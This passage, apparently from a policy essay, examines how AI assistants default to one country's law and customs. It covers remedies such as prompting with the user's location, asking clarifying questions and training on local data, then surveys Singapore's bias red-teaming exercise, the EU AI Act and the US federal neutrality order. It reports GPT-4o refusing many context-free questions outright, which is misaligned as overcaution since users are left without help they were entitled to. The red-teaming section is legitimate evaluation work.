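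Finally, an audit of outputs can't show whether anyone acts on them. A tenant may notice the word "statute" or the dollar signs and ignore the advice. An auditor could randomly give people one of two answers to the same deposit problem and ask what they would do next. Both answers would assume American law, but only the second would state that assumption. The sample should include recent immigrants. If half the people in the first group would send the useless letter and stating the assumption cut that to 35%, the study would need about 170 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, far fewer than the 13,600 per group that a study of values might need.

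## Remedies and rules

In the invented audit of deposit advice, 44% of British tenants got an unsuitable answer, almost always because they hadn't said where they lived. The developer could add the country to the tenants' prompts, have the assistant ask which country they live in, have the assistant answer for several countries at once, or train the model on more British material. Adding the country is easiest because it takes one line in the standing instructions and no retraining.

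### Telling the model where the user is

Naming the country in the prompt works well for factual questions. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, which Evans co-wrote, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, and it answered orange. When the question mentioned Japan, it answered green, which is correct there.

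The researchers then compared English questions that began with a sentence such as "I live in Turkey" with the same questions asked in Turkish without naming a country. The seven models usually scored more than 10 percentage points higher on the English version, and a small multilingual model scored 68 points higher on it than on the Bengali version. Adding a single local word to the question, such as the name of a dish or a currency, made the gap much smaller in every model and language. One word can't have improved a model's Bengali, so poor Bengali could explain some of that model's gap but not all of it.

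Models don't always use what they can infer about a user. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (Miao, Zhu and Shwartz, 2026) tested this with units of measurement. In 3,672 short conversations, a user from one of ten countries asked about a photograph, for example what temperature it showed, and a good answer would use the units of the user's country. The conversations contained clues to the country, such as a purchase from the French shop Fnac. The best models could name the country about 80% of the time after one clue and almost always after two, but they still often answered in the wrong units. Stating the country narrowed the gap between identifying the country and using its units for every family of models except Llama. Telling the models to work out the user's background before answering closed the gap for the larger models, but made the computation longer.

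Units of measurement are an easy case because most countries have official ones. Even so, the researchers had to leave Britain out of the questions about distance and room size because people there use both metric and imperial units.

Opinions respond less reliably to naming a country in the prompt. Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, gave eight models Hofstede's 24-question survey, first without naming a country and then naming each of six. They added up the distances between the answers and the country's real scores. Naming the country brought seven of the models closer overall. By country, the total distance fell by 22% for India, 19% for Japan, 17% for China and 13% for the United States, but rose by 4% for Iran and 14% for France. When told to be French, all eight models gave answers closer to the American scores than to the French ones. Tao and colleagues'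 prompt for Finland also backfired.

The paper also says that the French prompt moved every model towards the United States, but its own figures contradict this. DeepSeek-V3.1 was 52 units from the American scores with no country named and 60 units away when told to be French, and at least two other models moved away too. The distances are also rather fragile. The score for power distance, for instance, is

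35 × (Q7 − Q2) + 25 × (Q20 − Q23) + a constant

where Q7 is the average answer to question 7. If that average changes by one point, the score changes by 35. Luther and Brown attribute most of the differences they found to one or two questions per scale.

The failure to expect from naming a country is stereotyping. Veselovsky and colleagues had models write 30 stories for each of 24 prompts, with and without a country. With the country, the stories were more alike (average similarity rose from 0.333 to 0.359 for the larger Gemma model, though GPT-4o's small rise could be chance), and a model acting as judge rated them as more stereotyped. The team got better results by changing the model's internal numbers, or "state", while it was answering:

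steered state = original state + α × (average state with local context − average state without it)

where α sets the strength of the push. Steered stories kept their variety and were less stereotyped. But only someone with access to the weights can do this.

Even an accurate account of a country can be wrong for the person asking. A couple in Jaipur, for example, may want a ten-minute ceremony at a registry office. *The Culture Within* (2026) describes training examples in which someone asks for something other than what local custom prescribes. A "teacher" model, which is also given the documented custom, writes the answer for the "student" model to learn from. *NORMCRAFT* (2026) has a separate model write up to three notes on the relevant customs, or report that the question needs none. Its instructions forbid it to infer a person's culture from their name or language. This prevents a woman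 called Priya in Leeds from getting a plan for a wedding in Jaipur, but it also discards clues that are often right. A system could instead ask the user when it finds such clues.

### Asking, or giving more than one answer

Saha, Pandey and Choudhury (2025), in *Meta-Cultural Competence*, argue that noticing when an answer depends on culture matters more than knowledge of any particular culture. "Meta-cultural competence" means recognising that customs vary, being open about what one doesn't know, and finding out efficiently from the user. Their example is driving. About two-thirds of countries drive on the right, so when a question names no country the uncertainty, measured as entropy, should be

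−(⅔ × log₂ ⅔ + ⅓ × log₂ ⅓) ≈ 0.92 bits

and it should fall to zero when the question names Kenya. A model whose uncertainty falls in this way has the information it needs to decide when to ask.

In a test of Llama 3.1 8B with 25 questions about five countries, naming the country reduced the model's uncertainty on fewer than half of the questions for every country, and on only 24% for Iran. This is a small model from 2024 that got fewer than half of the answers right even with the country named, so the result is weak evidence about current models. The experiment also didn't test whether the model would ask the user anything.

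When a question lacks cultural context, asking the user for it is better than refusing to answer. When Veselovsky and colleagues gave GPT-4o no cultural context, it refused to answer 64% of the questions about cities and 32% of those about names. Refusing avoids defaulting to the wrong culture, but users then have to work out what context was missing.

The deposit example gives an idea of what asking could achieve. If the assistant always asked the 60% of tenants who leave the country out, and they replied, unsuitable answers would fall from 44% to 5%. Most tenants would have to send one more message. If it asked only half of them, the figure would be

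(0.30 × 0.70) + (0.70 × 0.05) ≈ 0.25

so an assistant that often misses the need to ask loses about half of the benefit.

Giving several answers saves the extra message, but the user has to know which answer applies. Mor-Lan and colleagues told the people writing their answer key to list the legal drinking ages for English speakers as "18", "19" and "21". That is fine for marking a test, but a nineteen-year-old in Ohio needs to know which age applies there. The length of the list also depends on the language. Their questions cover two countries for Portuguese, seven for English and 20 for Spanish, so the answers could fit in one sentence for a Portuguese speaker but might need a table for a Spanish speaker.

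### Training on local material

More local text can help where a model does badly even though it has learned about the country. Luther and Brown describe pretraining models for Sweden and Japan as expensive, with limited results. Further training of an existing model is cheaper, but it can also change how the model behaves in other languages, as it did with Bllossom.

Saha and colleagues use a thought experiment to argue that local data can never be enough. An octopus taps a telegraph cable between two islands and learns to imitate the messages that two pairs of friends send each other. Then a third pair arrives, with habits and shared memories that the octopus has never encountered. It could learn their patterns too, but a fourth pair may follow. New cultures keep appearing in the same way, because any mix of region, religion, age and profession can form one, and nearly everyone belongs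 to some group that is rare in the training data. This is a convincing argument that local data can't cover every culture, but such data is still useful. A developer who collects more writing about weddings in Lagos, for example, would help many couples there.

Farrell and colleagues point out that cultural technologies create conflict between the people who produce information and those who distribute it, because each side profits when the other's share is small. They expect the conflict to be especially sharp for large models, which a few companies own. An audit that finds a shortage of Hausa text makes such text more valuable, but it doesn't settle how the money is divided between the writers and the companies.

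Smart and colleagues warn that collecting language data can repeat the extractive habits of colonial rule. In some communities, people regard the language as belonging to all of them, or to the land, so paying one speaker for recordings may not be enough. Many languages are mainly spoken and some have no written form, so developers can't just copy text from the web. Smart and colleagues want communities to get the skills and technology to do this work on their own terms. This would be slower, and a community might refuse, in which case models would continue to work poorly in its language.

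Testing raises the same question about who does the work. Miao and colleagues paid annotators $15 an hour to answer on behalf of users from ten countries. The annotators had all lived in the country they answered for during at least five of the previous fifteen years, but most now lived in the United States or Britain.

### Editors, libel law and the SEC

Developers have little reason to bear these costs unless someone makes them. Farrell and colleagues note that people built institutions to restrain earlier technologies. Print got editors, peer review and libel law, and markets got deposit insurance and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading in the United States. These institutions worked unevenly and needed constant revision, and they came about only because people inside and outside the industries pushed for them.

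An editor for a large model might be someone with local knowledge and the power to delay a release or change its standing instructions. Nobody can read every answer before it goes out, so this editor would have to review samples. Outside auditors who publish their methods would do the job of peer reviewers.

Libel law is a weaker model, because it lets identifiable people sue but generally not whole nations. The people of Mogadishu couldn't sue over a description of their city that mentions only war. A tenant who lost a deposit by following the wrong country's law has a more definite injury, but that injury is closer to the harm from bad professional advice than to libel.

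The SEC may be the most useful precedent. Much of its work is making companies disclose information so that investors can judge for themselves. Developers could similarly publish which countries and languages their training data covers, what their standing instructions say about location, and which defaults their own tests have found. Disclosure suits cultural defaults because a regulator often couldn't say what the right default would be. It would also give users a written standard they could object to, as Chicago's wheat farmers had.

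### Singapore's red-teaming exercise

Governments have begun to test for cultural bias and to make rules about neutrality. The *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes an exercise that IMDA, Singapore's digital regulator, ran in late 2024 with the nonprofit Humane Intelligence. In the main event, 54 specialists from nine Asian countries, in fields such as linguistics and sociology, posed as ordinary users and tried to get biased answers out of four models, in English and in a regional language. Each country's team chose which kinds of bias to prioritize, such as caste in India and physical appearance in South Korea. The participants flagged 2,209 answers, and trained annotators accepted 1,335 of them as biased.

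Prompted to write a conversation between three Singaporean prisoners convicted of gambling, drunkenness and drug use, the model gave the gambler a Chinese name, the drunk an Indian one and the drug user a Malay one. This matches local stereotypes, but a model assigning those names at random would match them one time in six, because there are only six ways to assign three names to three crimes.

The headline figures also need careful reading. IMDA reports that 86.1% of the accepted cases took a single prompt and concludes that bias is easy to elicit, but the scoring encouraged single prompts and gave no points for exchanges of four or more prompts. Annotators accepted 67% of flagged answers in regional languages and 49% in English. IMDA takes this as a sign of weaker safeguards outside English, but the percentages only measure how often annotators agreed with participants' flags. Comparing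 the safeguards would also require counting the failed attempts.

Annotation was the hardest part, according to the report, and annotators disliked having to choose between "harmful" and "not harmful". In one borderline case, a man from the Indian state of Bihar was looking for a partner, and the model suggested cities in Bihar. A participant flagged this as lacking regional inclusivity, though many people there would find the suggestion sensible.

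The exercise set no standard that a company must meet. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) brought together over 80 participants from 14 Asian countries, but it tested for data leaks instead of bias. Work on languages continues elsewhere. Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* covers joint tests that Singapore led with Japan and Britain. In 2025 the Indian government's AI programme, IndiaAI, was planning a similar exercise on bias between India's regions.

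Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act requires the data behind "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to take account of the geographical setting in which people will use the systems. This requirement wouldn't cover a general chatbot's wedding advice. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics asks states to protect cultural diversity but isn't binding.

### The American demand for neutrality

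The United States has a binding rule that applies only to federal purchasing. President Trump's July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions accurately and admitting uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means not manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

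The detailed requirements mostly concern paperwork. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), the White House budget office's guidance, requires agencies to ask vendors for a usage policy, a summary of how the model works and was tested, guidance for users, and a way to report bad outputs. Agencies may also ask for the model's standing instructions, the results of bias tests, and any changes made to satisfy a foreign government. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. The guidance lapses in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

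Agencies have since taken different approaches. The Department of Energy (2026) issued instructions on the principles in May. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that a Pentagon memo of 20 October describes compliance as mandatory and supplies model contract language. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, softened its AI clause after companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to the draft (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

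Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the new GSA contract clause drops the ban on "partisan or ideological judgments" and calls for "reasonable efforts" to make models answer factually. The government can still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend its use at any time. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026. The law firm Wiley says in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* that formal rulemaking will follow.

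### Whether anyone can comply

A vendor can largely meet a demand for accuracy, and an agency can test whether it has. A demand for equal treatment is harder to meet and to test. The budget office suggests using pairs of prompts on political topics, such as requests for a speech in favour of a tax cut and a speech against it. Such tests are useful when the two requests are equivalent, but political opponents often disagree about what counts as equivalent. No model can be neutral if neutrality means assuming nothing that the user didn't say.

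The order covers only intentional judgements and accepts disclosure, so it hardly touches cultural defaults. It doesn't prohibit a model that gives everyone a Texan wedding plan because of what was on the web, but it might prohibit a developer from deliberately varying the people in its model's pictures, since its definition of DEI includes "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs". In practice, the order comes close to treating whatever the training data produced as neutral and any correction as bias.

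There is still a good case for such a rule. Citizens of every party pay for government software and have to rely on it, and the government, like any buyer, may specify what it wants. Civil services already expect officials to keep their politics out of their work, and this can succeed without proof that the officials have no opinions. The order also cites a real failure, an image generator that changed the race of the Founding Fathers and the Vikings. The disclosure requirements could be valuable too, since they let agencies see instructions and filters that ordinary users can't.

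The first objection to the order is that its definition of neutrality singles out one side's ideas. The definition lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts that make a model ideological, so an accurate summary of research on either might count against a vendor, and the order's two principles would then conflict. The government in office also decides what counts as ideological. A company that could lose a contract has reason to be more cautious than the order requires, and the Atlantic Council expects similar caution from Russian developers. If the company sells one model to everybody, that caution will also affect its other customers. A later administration could use the same powers against a different list of ideas.

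On balance, the disclosure requirements are easier to defend than the demand for neutrality. A rule that made systems state which country's law or customs an answer assumes would be easier to obey and to check. The order already takes a similar approach in its exception for judgements that users can readily see. Federal agencies would need such a rule less than most, because American law is usually the right default for their users. But rental deposit rules differ between states, so a federal housing chatbot would still have to ask tenants which state they live in.
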